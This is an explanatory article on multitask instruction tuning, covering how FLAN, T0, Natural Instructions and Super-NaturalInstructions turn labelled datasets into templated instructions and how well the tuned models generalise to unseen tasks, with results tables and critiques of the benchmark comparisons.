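# FLAN, T0 and multitask instruction tuning: training language models on templated tasks to follow unseen instructions

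## How labelled datasets become instructions, and the first test of the idea

Multitask instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out tasks from written descriptions. Researchers start with a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. They rewrite many labelled datasets as written instructions with target answers, then fine-tune the model (train it further) on all of them at once. Finally, they test it on tasks left out of the fine-tuning. Several groups developed the method between 2021 and 2023, and the best-known resulting models are Google's FLAN and T0, from the BigScience research collaboration. "Instruction tuning" later also came to mean training chat assistants on example replies to users, which is a different procedure with different data.

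In 2020 and 2021, there were two main ways to get a pretrained model to do a particular job. One was to fine-tune it on a labelled dataset for that job. Bosma and Wei (2021), in *Introducing FLAN*, pointed out that this takes many examples and requires storing a separate set of model weights for every task. The other was prompting, where the user writes the task as text for the model to continue. To classify a film review, for instance, the user could write "The review 'best RomCom since Pretty Woman' is" and see whether the model continues with "positive" or "negative". A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt adds some solved examples.

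GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI described in 2020, popularised prompting, but on several kinds of task it did much worse without solved examples in the prompt. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) reports GPT-3's scores with and without them. On CommitmentBank, a dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, GPT-3 scored 46.4% zero-shot and 82.1% few-shot. The test set has only 56 items, so the gap amounts to 20 questions. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the scores were 14.6% and 29.9%. Examples helped little on the first round of ANLI, a deliberately difficult NLI benchmark, where they raised GPT-3's score from 34.6% to 36.8% and guessing gets 33.3%. Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 does worse zero-shot because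 a prompt without examples often bears little resemblance to anything in the pretraining text.

Researchers had trained single models on many tasks before FLAN and T0. In *The Natural Language Decathlon*, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018) trained one network on ten tasks, including translation and writing database queries, by framing each as question answering. Google's T5 put a short tag naming the dataset before each input, and UnifiedQA (2020) used one fixed format for 20 question-answering datasets. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), who introduced T0 in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, wrote that models trained on a single format typically fail to generalize to new wordings, or to tasks that the format cannot express.

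### From a dataset row to a training example

A row of an NLI dataset has three fields. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the premise reports that the cosmonaut Valery Polyakov spent a record 438 days in space in 1994 and 1995. The hypothesis is "Russians hold the record for the longest stay in space", and the label is "entailment". Nothing in the row tells a model what to do with the two sentences. A template supplies that: it is a text pattern with slots for the fields. Here are two of the FLAN templates for such a dataset, slightly simplified:

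```
{premise}
Based on the paragraph above, can we conclude that {hypothesis}?
OPTIONS: yes / no

{premise}
Can we infer the following?
{hypothesis}
OPTIONS: yes / no
```

A program copies the fields into the slots and turns the label into the target text, which is "yes" under either wording. In T0's system, the target has its own template. The dataset stores the label as a number (0, 1 or 2), and the template's author supplies the words for these numbers, such as "yes", "maybe" and "no".

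The OPTIONS line lists the permitted answers, which makes a scoring problem less likely. Earlier work classified by comparing the probabilities a model gave to "yes" and "no". But a model may spread its probability over several ways of saying yes, so the exact word "yes" gets less than it should.

Much of the appeal of templates is that they take little work to produce. Bosma and Wei noted that writing a large set of instructions from scratch would have taken considerable resources. FLAN has ten handwritten templates for each of its 62 datasets, about 620 in total, and a program fills them in with examples from the datasets. The T0 team instead put out an open call, and 36 people in 8 countries wrote templates. By the time of the paper, the shared pool held 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task should be able to understand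 the prompt.

That rule is a change from earlier prompts. Wei and colleagues wrote out one NLI pair in three styles. The T5 version opens with the tag "cb", for CommitmentBank, which means nothing to a model that never trained on that dataset. The GPT-3 version is worded like a quiz and ends with "true, false, or neither? answer:". The FLAN version gives the premise and the hypothesis, followed by the question "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?", roughly as one might ask a person. Pretrained models handle the FLAN style poorly. Given the sentence "The dog runs" and a request to translate it into French, FLAN's base model continued in English with "The dog runs after the cat". So the model also has to train on the rewritten data.

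The training itself is ordinary. Let $x$ be the filled-in instruction and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the tokens of the target (words or pieces of words). Training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token. Suppose the target is the single token "yes". If the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39; once that probability has risen to 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The sum runs over the target only. Webson and colleagues stress that T0 never trains to generate its input, so it gets no credit for predicting the paragraph about Polyakov. McCann and colleagues had already used a token-by-token loss of this form in 2018. What multitask instruction tuning changed was the text that goes into $x$ and $y$, and the fact that the model starts out pretrained.

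Some templates run a task backwards, which later work called input inversion. Up to three of the ten FLAN templates for a dataset do this. *FLAN 500*, a sample of templated examples on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, includes one from ANLI whose whole instruction is "Generate a context and a hypothesis." The target is a paragraph about a botanical garden in Bogotá, followed by the hypothesis that the garden is in South America. Applied to the Polyakov row, this template would move the premise and the hypothesis into the target. No model could predict such a target word for word, because the instruction doesn't mention Bogotá or cosmonauts. At most, a model can learn what a premise and a matching hypothesis look like. Other inverted templates give more information about the answer, such as one that supplies a question and asks for an article that answers it. T0's mixture also includes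 inverted tasks, such as writing a document from its summary. T0 was trained on these for variety but not evaluated on them, because the scores would not be comparable with the original benchmarks.

### Mixing datasets of very different sizes

CommitmentBank has 250 training examples, while some translation datasets have more than ten million. If a training run simply pooled everything, the model would see almost nothing but translation. FLAN's pipeline therefore keeps at most 30,000 examples from each dataset, and then applies a second, tighter cap when it decides how often to draw from each. With $n_i$ examples in dataset $i$, the share of draws that go to it is

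$$w_i = \frac{\min(n_i,\ 3000)}{\sum_j \min(n_j,\ 3000)}$$

For example, a mixture of three datasets with 400, 3,000 and 30,000 examples has capped sizes of 400, 3,000 and 3,000, which total 6,400.

| Examples in dataset | Size after cap | Share of draws with cap | Share without cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 6.25% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 46.9% | 89.8% |

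Under the cap, a row in the 400-example dataset comes up exactly as often as a row in the 3,000-example one, so the cap does not favour small datasets as such. Rows in the largest dataset come up a tenth as often. T0's cap was looser. It counted any dataset with over 500,000 examples as having 500,000 divided by its number of templates, so such a dataset with ten templates counted as having 50,000.

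### What counts as a new task

In ordinary supervised learning, a model $M$ trains on labelled examples of one task, and the test is whether $M(x) = y$ for other examples of the same task. A sentiment classifier trains on some film reviews and labels different ones. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, call this instance-level generalization. They wanted to measure something harder, task-level generalization:

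$$M(I_t, x) = y \quad \text{for a task } t \text{ that is not in the training set}$$

Here $I_t$ is the written instruction for task $t$. The model might train on grammar checking and question answering, and then have to sort questions by type. It gets no training data for that task, only the instruction.

The definition doesn't specify how different $t$ must be from the training tasks, and this difference affects the scores a lot. Mishra and colleagues tried four splits. In the random split, they set aside 12 tasks for testing, two from each of six broad categories, and trained on the other 49. This split is a fairly easy test because two tasks made from the same dataset can end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set. The other three splits leave out a single task, every task from one source dataset, or every task in one category.

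### Natural Instructions

Natural Instructions, the dataset that Mishra and colleagues built for this, has 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. They started from nine existing datasets made by paid crowdworkers and asked the datasets' creators for the instructions the workers had followed. The FLAN and T0 teams instead wrote their own instructions for datasets that already existed. Crowdsourcing a dataset usually takes several steps, and Mishra and colleagues turned the steps into separate tasks. Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, yielded one task of writing questions about a passage and another of answering them. The collection therefore includes tasks that no standard benchmark covers, such as writing a plausible wrong answer.

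They edited every instruction into one schema, spending up to 34 hours on a task. The fields are a title, a one-sentence prompt, a definition, things to avoid, points of emphasis, and positive and negative examples with reasons and suggested corrections. One task, from a dataset about common-sense knowledge of time, is to write a question about how long an event lasts. The things to avoid include questions whose answer is in the text. One positive example, for a sentence about Jack playing basketball after school, is "How long did Jack play basketball?" A negative example is a question about how long someone did his homework when the sentence already gives two hours. Independent annotators found the instructions easy to follow and got more than 96% of a sample of 240 items right.

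These instructions contain solved examples, so the experiments were not zero-shot, whereas FLAN and T0 were tested on instructions alone. The model was the base version of BART, which has 140 million parameters. That was small even for 2021, and FLAN and T0 were far larger. The researchers trained BART with and without the instructions and scored its outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. They also gave the full instructions to GPT-3, without training it on the collection.

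| Left out of training | BART, no instructions | BART, full instructions | GPT-3, full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 random tasks | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| All question-generation tasks | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| All tasks from the QASC dataset | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| QASC question generation only | 20 | 56 | 33 |

Instructions improved BART's score on every split. On the random split, the score rose by 19 points and more than doubled, although the abstract reports the gain as 19%. With a whole category left out, the score rose from 6 to 17, which is still poor.

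The baseline without instructions is a low bar, however. In this collection, the same passage and question can call for the right answer in one task and a deliberately wrong one in another, and a model that receives only the passage and question cannot tell which. Scores by category on the random split suggest that this matters. With instructions, classification rose from 0 to 52, question generation from 26 to 46 and answer generation from 6 to 25, while the other three categories gained four points or fewer. The 0 on classification is unsurprising, since a model without instructions cannot know which labels are allowed. In one classification task, the right answers are "span", "number" and "date", which nobody would guess from the input alone. So part of the gain probably comes from telling the model what form the answer should take.

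A better comparison is between shorter and longer instructions. With only the one-sentence prompt, BART averaged 20. Adding the definition raised the average to 30, and adding positive examples as well raised it to 33, one point above the full schema. The definition helped most on classification, raising the score from 7 to 50. Positive examples mattered most for question generation, which seems easier to learn from examples than from a definition.

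Mishra and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, testing each time on six tasks, one per category, and averaging over five random selections. BART improved with more tasks when it was trained with instructions, but extra tasks made no real difference without them. This may be the paper's most consequential result, since it implied that a bigger collection would produce a better model. Super-NaturalInstructions later applied the same approach to many more tasks.

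The paper's most eye-catching result, that BART beat GPT-3, a model over a thousand times its size, by 32 to 24, depended heavily on one field of the instruction schema, the negative examples. When Mishra and colleagues removed them, BART rose to 35 and GPT-3 to 44. They read the smaller effect on BART as a sign that training had let it partly recover from the confusing examples, which seems plausible. On that reading, though, the original comparison tested robustness to a particular prompt layout. Even with the negative examples in place, GPT-3 led by 33 to 17 when BART had trained on no question-generation tasks.

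Two details of the set-up make the comparison even harder to interpret. The GPT-3 engine was davinci-instruct, which OpenAI had already adapted to follow instructions, so both models in the comparison were tuned. In a separate zero-shot check on Quoref questions, the instruct version scored 47 and plain GPT-3 scored 13. The researchers also left GPT-3's output limit at its default of 16 tokens, which could have cut off good long answers but could equally have removed some of the irrelevant text that they complained it tended to add.

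For a rough upper bound, they trained a separate BART model on each task's own labelled data. Those models averaged 66, about twice the score of the BART model that was given only instructions for the tasks. Many of that model's wrong outputs seem to have the right form but make no sense. When instructed to write a question from the fact that graduations are used to measure the volume of substances, it produced "How many substances are there in volume?"

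## FLAN and T0: results on kinds of task left out of training

FLAN and T0 were also tested on whole kinds of task left out of training. FLAN has 137 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as BART, and T0 has 11 billion.

### Two ways of leaving a task out

Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type. They counted a dataset as unseen only if the training data included nothing from any cluster it belonged to. To test NLI, they trained a pretrained model, LaMDA-PT, on the other clusters. To test translation, they started again from LaMDA-PT and left out translation. "FLAN" is therefore a family of models, and each score comes from the model trained without the relevant cluster. LaMDA-PT is a decoder-only model, which handles input and output as a single stream of text and learns by predicting the next token. Each tuning run took about 60 hours on 128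 processor cores and used under 2% as many training steps as pretraining.

Webson and colleagues trained one main model and left out four task types at once: NLI, sentence completion, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to) and word sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning a word has in context). The training mixture had 39 datasets, with prompts from the publicly written pool, which the team named the Public Pool of Prompts (P3). They started from T5, an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network reads the whole input and another writes the output. T5 had learned by filling in hidden stretches of text, so they used T5+LM, a version with some extra next-token training.

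| | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LaMDA-PT, 137 billion parameters | T5+LM, 11 billion parameters |
| Architecture | Decoder-only | Encoder-decoder |
| Prompts | Ten templates per dataset, by the research team | About eight per dataset, by public contributors |
| Held-out design | A separate model for each cluster | One model, four task types left out |
| Score used against GPT-3 | Best template on development data | Median over all prompts |

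The two teams disagreed about which tasks are too close to NLI to train on when testing it. Wei and colleagues left out paraphrase detection. Webson and colleagues kept it, arguing that a paraphrase has to hold in both directions while entailment runs only one way. They were more worried about sentence completion, which they left out of training but FLAN included for its NLI test. So neither test of NLI is stricter in every respect.

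### Scores against GPT-3 and the untuned models

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 datasets it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3's prompt included solved examples. T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, with about a sixteenth as many parameters. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the teams handled variation in prompt wording differently.

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect the score. On CommitmentBank, FLAN averaged 64.1% over its templates, with a standard deviation of 14.7 points. For the count of 20 out of 25, Wei and colleagues used the template that did best on a small labelled development set, usually 200 examples. The template chosen for CommitmentBank scored 83.9%. This method uses labels from a task that is supposed to be new, though only to choose between wordings. Webson and colleagues avoided it because it leaks information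 about the test task. They reported the median over all of a dataset's prompts, which is closer to what a user could expect from an instruction written without any tuning.

GPT-3's published scores come from one prompt per dataset, probably a carefully chosen one. Webson and colleagues checked this on RTE, an NLI dataset with two possible answers, by giving GPT-3 the ten prompts they had used for T0. One was the prompt from the GPT-3 paper, and it scored 58.8%, below the published 63.5%. The other nine had a median of 53.0%, barely better than guessing. Comparing T0's median with GPT-3's published score is therefore probably unfair to T0. FLAN's comparison with GPT-3 uses one selected prompt for each model.

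Comparing the tuned models with their untuned base models measures the effect of tuning more directly. This table shows zero-shot accuracy in per cent, using the mean over templates for FLAN and the median over prompts for T5+LM and T0.

| Dataset | Guessing | LaMDA-PT | FLAN | T5+LM | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 (NLI) | 33.3 | 39.6 | 47.7 | 32.9 | 44.7 |
| CommitmentBank (NLI) | 33.3 | 42.9 | 64.1 | 33.9 | 78.6 |
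| RTE (NLI) | 50.0 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 51.8 | 81.2 |
| StoryCloze (completion) | 50.0 | 79.5 | 92.2 | 48.9 | 94.7 |
| COPA (completion) | 50.0 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 55.0 | 90.8 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 25.0 | 57.0 | 56.4 | 27.7 | 33.7 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50.0 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 50.7 | 60.5 |

T0's gains look much bigger than FLAN's, but part of the difference comes from the baselines. T5+LM received the same prompts as T0 and could hardly use them, so most of its scores are close to guessing. LaMDA-PT received the prompts written for GPT-3, because with FLAN's instructions it scored near zero on most tasks that require writing an answer. FLAN's gains are therefore measured against a base model given prompts that suit it, while T0's also include learning to use the prompts at all.

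On tasks with free-text answers, tuning seems to have helped about as much as solved examples. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions, and LaMDA-PT answered 18.4% of its development set correctly zero-shot and 55.1% with ten examples. FLAN got 55.0% with no examples. Translation from French to English shows the same pattern on BLEU, a 0 to 100 measure of overlap with a reference translation. LaMDA-PT scored 7.2 zero-shot and 34.7 with five examples, and FLAN scored 35.5 zero-shot. LaMDA-PT probably already had the facts needed for TriviaQA, and tuning taught it to respond to a question by answering it. FLAN is unlikely to have learned the answers during tuning, since its training left out the whole cluster of tasks that includes TriviaQA. On the first round of ANLI, however, tuning helped more than examples did. LaMDA-PT scored 39.0% with five examples, no better than without them, and FLAN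 scored 47.7%.

Both models still scored well below models fine-tuned on the target task. A T5 model the same size as T0 scored 92.5% on RTE after training on that dataset, 11 points above T0.

Test items could also have appeared in the pretraining text, so both teams searched for overlaps. Almost every item in the first two rounds of ANLI overlapped with LaMDA-PT's pretraining data, but nearly always in the premise rather than the hypothesis. Wei and colleagues found that FLAN did not generally do worse on items without overlap. Among T0's completion tasks, HellaSwag had the most overlap, at about 9% of its items.

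Webson and colleagues also tried 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that researchers built to be difficult and novel for language models. T0 beat T5+LM on all of them, but by very different margins. T0 scored 55.4% on logical deduction, compared with 31.0% for T5+LM, but only 51.8% against 50.0% on syllogisms and 52.7% against 52.3% on questions that need several implicit steps. The last two gains are so small that they are weak evidence of a new ability.

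### Where tuning did not help

Seven of FLAN's test datasets cover commonsense reasoning and coreference, mostly in the form of sentences to complete. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of them. It lost by no more than a point each on HellaSwag, Winogrande and WSC273. It fell further short on ReCoRD, which asks what a blank in a sentence refers to, scoring 67.8% against 90.2% for zero-shot GPT-3. Wei and colleagues explained that an instruction adds little on these tasks because they resemble pretraining, where the model already learns to continue a passage.

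Webson and colleagues tested this explanation on T0, which had done badly on HellaSwag. When they removed the instruction and left only the passage to continue, T0's score rose from 33.65% to 57.93%, about the same as FLAN's. The model could evidently do much of the task, and the instruction had lowered its score. On Winogrande, though, removing the instruction made little difference (62.15% without it, against a median of 60.46% with it), so the explanation accounts for only one of the two datasets on which T0 scored below GPT-3.

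T0 did even worse on LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage. It scored 18.7%, while a GPT-3 model of similar size, with 13 billion parameters, scored 72.5%. With GPT-3's prompt and version of the data, T0 scored 40.5%. Webson and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 had seen many of the test passages in pretraining, and they left LAMBADA out of the main results because it differs from the other completion tasks. That choice is defensible, but it removed a dataset on which T0 scored far below GPT-3.

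FLAN failed on some very simple instructions. It could not reliably return the second word of a sentence. When asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead.

### Training without the instructions

Wei and colleagues tested whether the gains came from the instructions or only from training on many labelled tasks. They retrained the model with the data in two other formats. In one, each example had only an input and an output, such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." In the other, each input also had a tag with the task and dataset name, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". The table gives average zero-shot scores on four held-out clusters.

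| Training format | Test format | NLI | Reading comprehension | Factual questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Names | Names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

The drop from 55.2 to 37.3 exaggerates the value of instructions, because the model in the second row was tuned on bare inputs and then tested with full instructions, a format it had never seen during tuning. The researchers had little choice but to include instructions in the test, since bare inputs don't identify the task.

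The last row is a better comparison because its training and test formats match. Names alone gave an average of 47.0, eight points below instructions. LaMDA-PT's zero-shot scores, averaged the same way, come to about 38, so names alone produced roughly half of FLAN's gain over its base model. Even this slightly overstates the contribution of names, because a tag that contains "Translation" and "to French" is already a short instruction.

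NLI is the exception, where the model trained on names scored 60.2 and the one trained on instructions scored 56.2. Wei and colleagues traced this to CommitmentBank, where the model trained on names scored 83.9% and FLAN averaged 64.1%. CommitmentBank has only 56 test items, so that gap is about 11 questions. Both models average about 54% on the other four NLI datasets, so the benefit of full instructions came from the other three clusters.

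### More datasets and more templates

Both teams found that a wider range of training data helped. Wei and colleagues held out NLI, commonsense reasoning and factual questions, and added the seven remaining clusters to training one at a time. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and showed no sign of levelling off. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one improved the average by almost 10%.

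T0's results are less consistent. Webson and colleagues wrote that the median score rose on all five datasets still held out of training when the mixture grew from 39 datasets to 49, and rose again at 55. But in their full table of scores, RTE fell from 81.2% to 65.0% and CommitmentBank from 78.6% to 71.4% when the mixture grew to 49 datasets. Both rose above their original level at 55.

The FLAN and T0 teams reached different conclusions about templates. Wei and colleagues trained FLAN with one, four or ten templates per dataset. The number had little effect when there was one dataset per cluster, and none when there were four. This surprised them, since they had written ten templates to stop the model from overfitting to one wording. They suggested that a model this large may not easily overfit to a single task.

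Webson and colleagues, by contrast, found that additional prompts helped T0. They compared no tuning, one prompt per dataset, an average of 5.7, and an average of 8.03, the number in the main model. These are the averages of the median scores in their table:

| Prompts per training dataset | All 11 held-out datasets | Without CommitmentBank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (T5+LM) | 43.2 | 44.2 |
| 1 | 57.3 | 57.9 |
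| 5.7 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| 8.03 | 62.5 | 60.9 |

The first prompt accounts for nearly three quarters of the total gain. The last step, from 5.7 to 8.03 prompts per dataset, doesn't really test wording, because the added prompts change the task, for example by inverting it. The step from 1 to 5.7, which does test wording, adds 2.7 points, or 1.6 without CommitmentBank. So the two teams' results are closer than they first appear. Extra wordings also helped T0 by narrowing the spread of scores across test prompts on 7 of the 11 datasets.

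Webson and colleagues suggested that the disagreement came from the variety of their prompts. In one, an administrator of the question site Quora wants to know whether two posts are duplicates that can be merged. FLAN's templates are shorter and more alike, so using ten of them may help little more than using one. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. For *The Flan Collection* (2023), Longpre, Hou and colleagues later tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on each team's data. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the P3 version scored 46.1% zero-shot and the FLAN version 41.4%. On a set of hard BIG-bench tasks, the FLAN version scored slightly higher, 28.1% to 26.0%. The collections also differ in their datasets, so even the MMLU gap can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

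### Model size

The two papers disagreed more sharply about small models. Wei and colleagues tuned versions of LaMDA-PT with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. On held-out tasks, tuning helped the two largest and made the other three worse. They thought this might be because learning the roughly 40 training tasks uses up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

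T0 didn't fit this account, since it had 11 billion parameters and improved a great deal. Webson and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter version and concluded that tuning helped at that size too. The evidence for this is weaker than for the full model, because their table compares the small T0 with an untuned 11-billion-parameter model, not an untuned 3-billion one. The small T0 clearly beat that baseline on five of the 11 datasets, including StoryCloze, where it scored 85.1% against 48.9%. On the other six it was within a point of the baseline, which was itself close to chance. Scores near chance can't fall much further, so this experiment could hardly have detected the kind of harm that Wei and colleagues saw.

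Webson and colleagues again offered the variety of their prompts as one explanation for the difference. The other was their base model, T5, an encoder-decoder that had learned by filling in hidden text, which earlier research had found to be better preparation for fine-tuning.

*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) tested the second explanation by pretraining several kinds of model on the same amount of text and tuning them all on T0's training data. An encoder-decoder pretrained to fill in hidden text reached 60.6% on T0's test datasets, while the same architecture pretrained to predict the next token reached 45.8%. The pretraining method therefore mattered a lot for this type of model.

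But a decoder-only model with next-token pretraining, the same general type as LaMDA-PT, also improved after tuning, from 42.4% to 51.4%. It had 4.8 billion parameters, fewer than the 8-billion model that tuning had made worse. It also rose from 44.2% to 50.4% on a second benchmark, though three of that benchmark's 31 datasets were in the training data. The second benchmark's prompts are modelled on GPT-3's, which the untuned model could handle better than T0's, so the gain did not come only from learning to read T0's prompts. T0's base model therefore helps explain why T0 gained so much, but not why the small FLAN models got worse.

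There is also evidence against the capacity explanation, which was that roughly 40 training tasks were enough to fill up an 8-billion-parameter model. Longpre and colleagues found that all but the smallest T5 models kept improving on held-out tasks as the training mixture grew to more than 1,800 tasks.

FLAN's lead author, Jason Wei, soon took a more cautious view of the threshold. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) listed instruction following through fine-tuning as an ability that appears at 68 billion parameters, based on the FLAN experiment. They added that T0 achieved something similar with 11 billion, and that better data, architectures or training methods can lower such thresholds. The 68-billion figure is best read as specific to one family of models and one training mixture. Neither Wang's team nor Longpre's retrained the 8-billion-parameter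 LaMDA-PT on T0's data, so it is still unclear whether FLAN's templates caused that model's decline.

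## More tasks and better mixtures: Super-NaturalInstructions and Flan 2022

FLAN and T0 improved as their designers added datasets, but each trained on only a few dozen. In 2022, Super-NaturalInstructions collected 1,616 tasks, and the Flan 2022 Collection combined most of them with the FLAN and T0 data. With that many tasks, researchers could measure how much the number of tasks matters and which other training choices affect the results.

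### A benchmark of 1,616 tasks

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Yizhong Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the 61-task Natural Instructions collection through an open call for tasks. The 88 contributors drew on existing datasets, intermediate steps from crowdsourcing projects, and small synthetic problems such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. The collection covers 76 task types and 55 languages.

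Each task has one instruction, with a definition and a few examples of right and wrong answers. The definitions average 57 words, compared with 25 for the prompts in T0's public pool and 8 for FLAN's. The definition for RTE, for example, gives the meaning of entailment and then the required output, which is "1" if the first sentence entails the second and "0" otherwise.

The researchers set aside 12 task types, which include 119 English tasks, for testing. They also removed from training any task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 English training tasks. They fine-tuned T5 on these to produce Tk-Instruct. Its prompts contained the task definition and two solved examples, so the main results are few-shot. Tk-Instruct generated its answers as text, which the researchers compared with the references using ROUGE-L. On classification tasks, FLAN and T0 had instead been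 scored on whether they gave the right option a higher probability than the others.

| Method | Parameters | ROUGE-L, 119 unseen English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer from a solved example | – | 28.5 |
| T5, untuned | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks' own data | 11 billion | 74.3 |

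Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned using human feedback, by 9.9 points with a sixteenth of the parameters. However, Tk-Instruct had the advantage of training on hundreds of tasks in the same format as the test tasks. The researchers also tested InstructGPT on only 20 items per task instead of 100 to save money. Tk-Instruct's high score does seem to reflect good answers, because crowdworkers rated its output at least as good as the reference on 77% of a sample.

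### Why T0 scored so low

T0 beat untuned T5 by only two points. This is odd because T0 had greatly outperformed a similar base model in its own tests, and this benchmark includes some of the same datasets. Wang and colleagues suspected that their prompts were too different in style from those T0 had trained on.

*OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a Meta project that merged eight task collections, shows one COPA item in several collections' formats. The item asks what happened after a terrorist set off a bomb. The target is the sentence "The bomb exploded." in T0's format and "1" in the Super-NaturalInstructions format, so a model that answers with the correct sentence gets no credit in the second format.

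Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, measured how much this kind of mismatch had lowered T0's scores. Only 65% of its answers on classification tasks were permitted labels. When they restricted its output to those labels, its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.3%. A Tk-Instruct model under the same restriction reached 47.1%, though it was far smaller than T0 and was trained on only ten examples per task. So T0 could do many of the classification tasks, but it often failed to work out from the definition what form the answer should take. The restriction can't help with free-text answers, where T0 scored 27.4 and the small Tk-Instruct 42.2.

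T0's skill therefore carried over to new tasks much better than to a new style of instruction. Smaller changes of wording also lower performance. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, recruited 36 graduate students to write new instructions for benchmark tasks. The five models they tabulated, including a version of T0 and two of Flan-T5, scored 2.2 to 5.6 points lower overall with the new instructions than with wordings from the training data. On seven BIG-bench datasets, Flan-T5 did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct but unfamiliar one, as long as the familiar one called for the same form of answer. The gap between familiar and new wordings did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

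More recent open models have a similar weakness. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports average MMLU accuracy of 42.2% when answer options were labelled with letters and 32.6% when they were labelled with Roman numerals, both much lower than with ordinary numbers. The paper attributes this to formatting patterns that models learn in instruction tuning.

### More tasks or more examples per task

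Wang and colleagues varied the number of training tasks for the 3-billion-parameter T5 and found that performance grew log-linearly. In other words, the score $S$ on unseen tasks follows roughly

$$S(N) = a + b \log_2 N$$

where $N$ is the number of training tasks and $b$ is the gain from each doubling. The model scored 48.4 with 128 tasks and 54.3 with all 757, which works out to about 2.3 points per doubling. That is a steady gain but an expensive one. If the trend continued, another 20 points would take roughly 300,000 tasks.

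Extra examples of the same tasks helped much less. Performance levelled off at 64 examples per task, or about 48,000 in total. The exact figure depends on the training settings, and Kung and Peng still saw gains up to 200 examples per task with larger batches and a higher learning rate. Even 200 is far fewer than the 30,000 examples per dataset that FLAN's pipeline allowed.

More tasks can also make up for a smaller model. A T5 with 770 million parameters scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter version trained on 128 tasks.

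Natural datasets differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of variety. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, used an artificial task in which each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, so the rule "ab becomes q" turns "zabm" into "zqm". They trained small models from scratch on a million examples, divided among different numbers of rules. The models never learned to apply new rules when trained on fewer than 300, however many examples each rule had, but always did with 1,000 or more, and the change came abruptly at around 400. Models trained only on rules with repeated letters failed on unrestricted rules, while training on a mixture of three restricted kinds was enough for success. The experiment separates variety from volume, though the threshold of 400 is specific to this toy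 problem.

*DIVE* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained to use software tools. More varied tasks improved performance with unfamiliar tools, while more data without more variety mainly improved familiar routines. *FineInstructions* (2026) used templates on a much larger scale, drawing on a pool of about 18 million to turn a pretraining corpus into 1.08 billion instructions. The number of distinct templates in use grew with roughly the 0.24 power of the number of documents, so ten times as many documents used only about 1.7 times as many templates.

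### What models use in an instruction

A Super-NaturalInstructions prompt describes the task twice, once in the definition and once through examples. Wang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on different parts of the prompt and tested each version on all the others. These are some of the ROUGE-L scores:

| Trained on | Tested with definition | Tested with two examples | Tested with both |
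|---|---|---|---|
| Task name only | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
| Definition | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

A model trained on definitions did poorly when given only examples, and a model trained on examples did even worse when given only a definition. Learning to use one kind of description evidently doesn't teach a model to use the other. The model trained on both came within three points of each single-format model on that model's own format.

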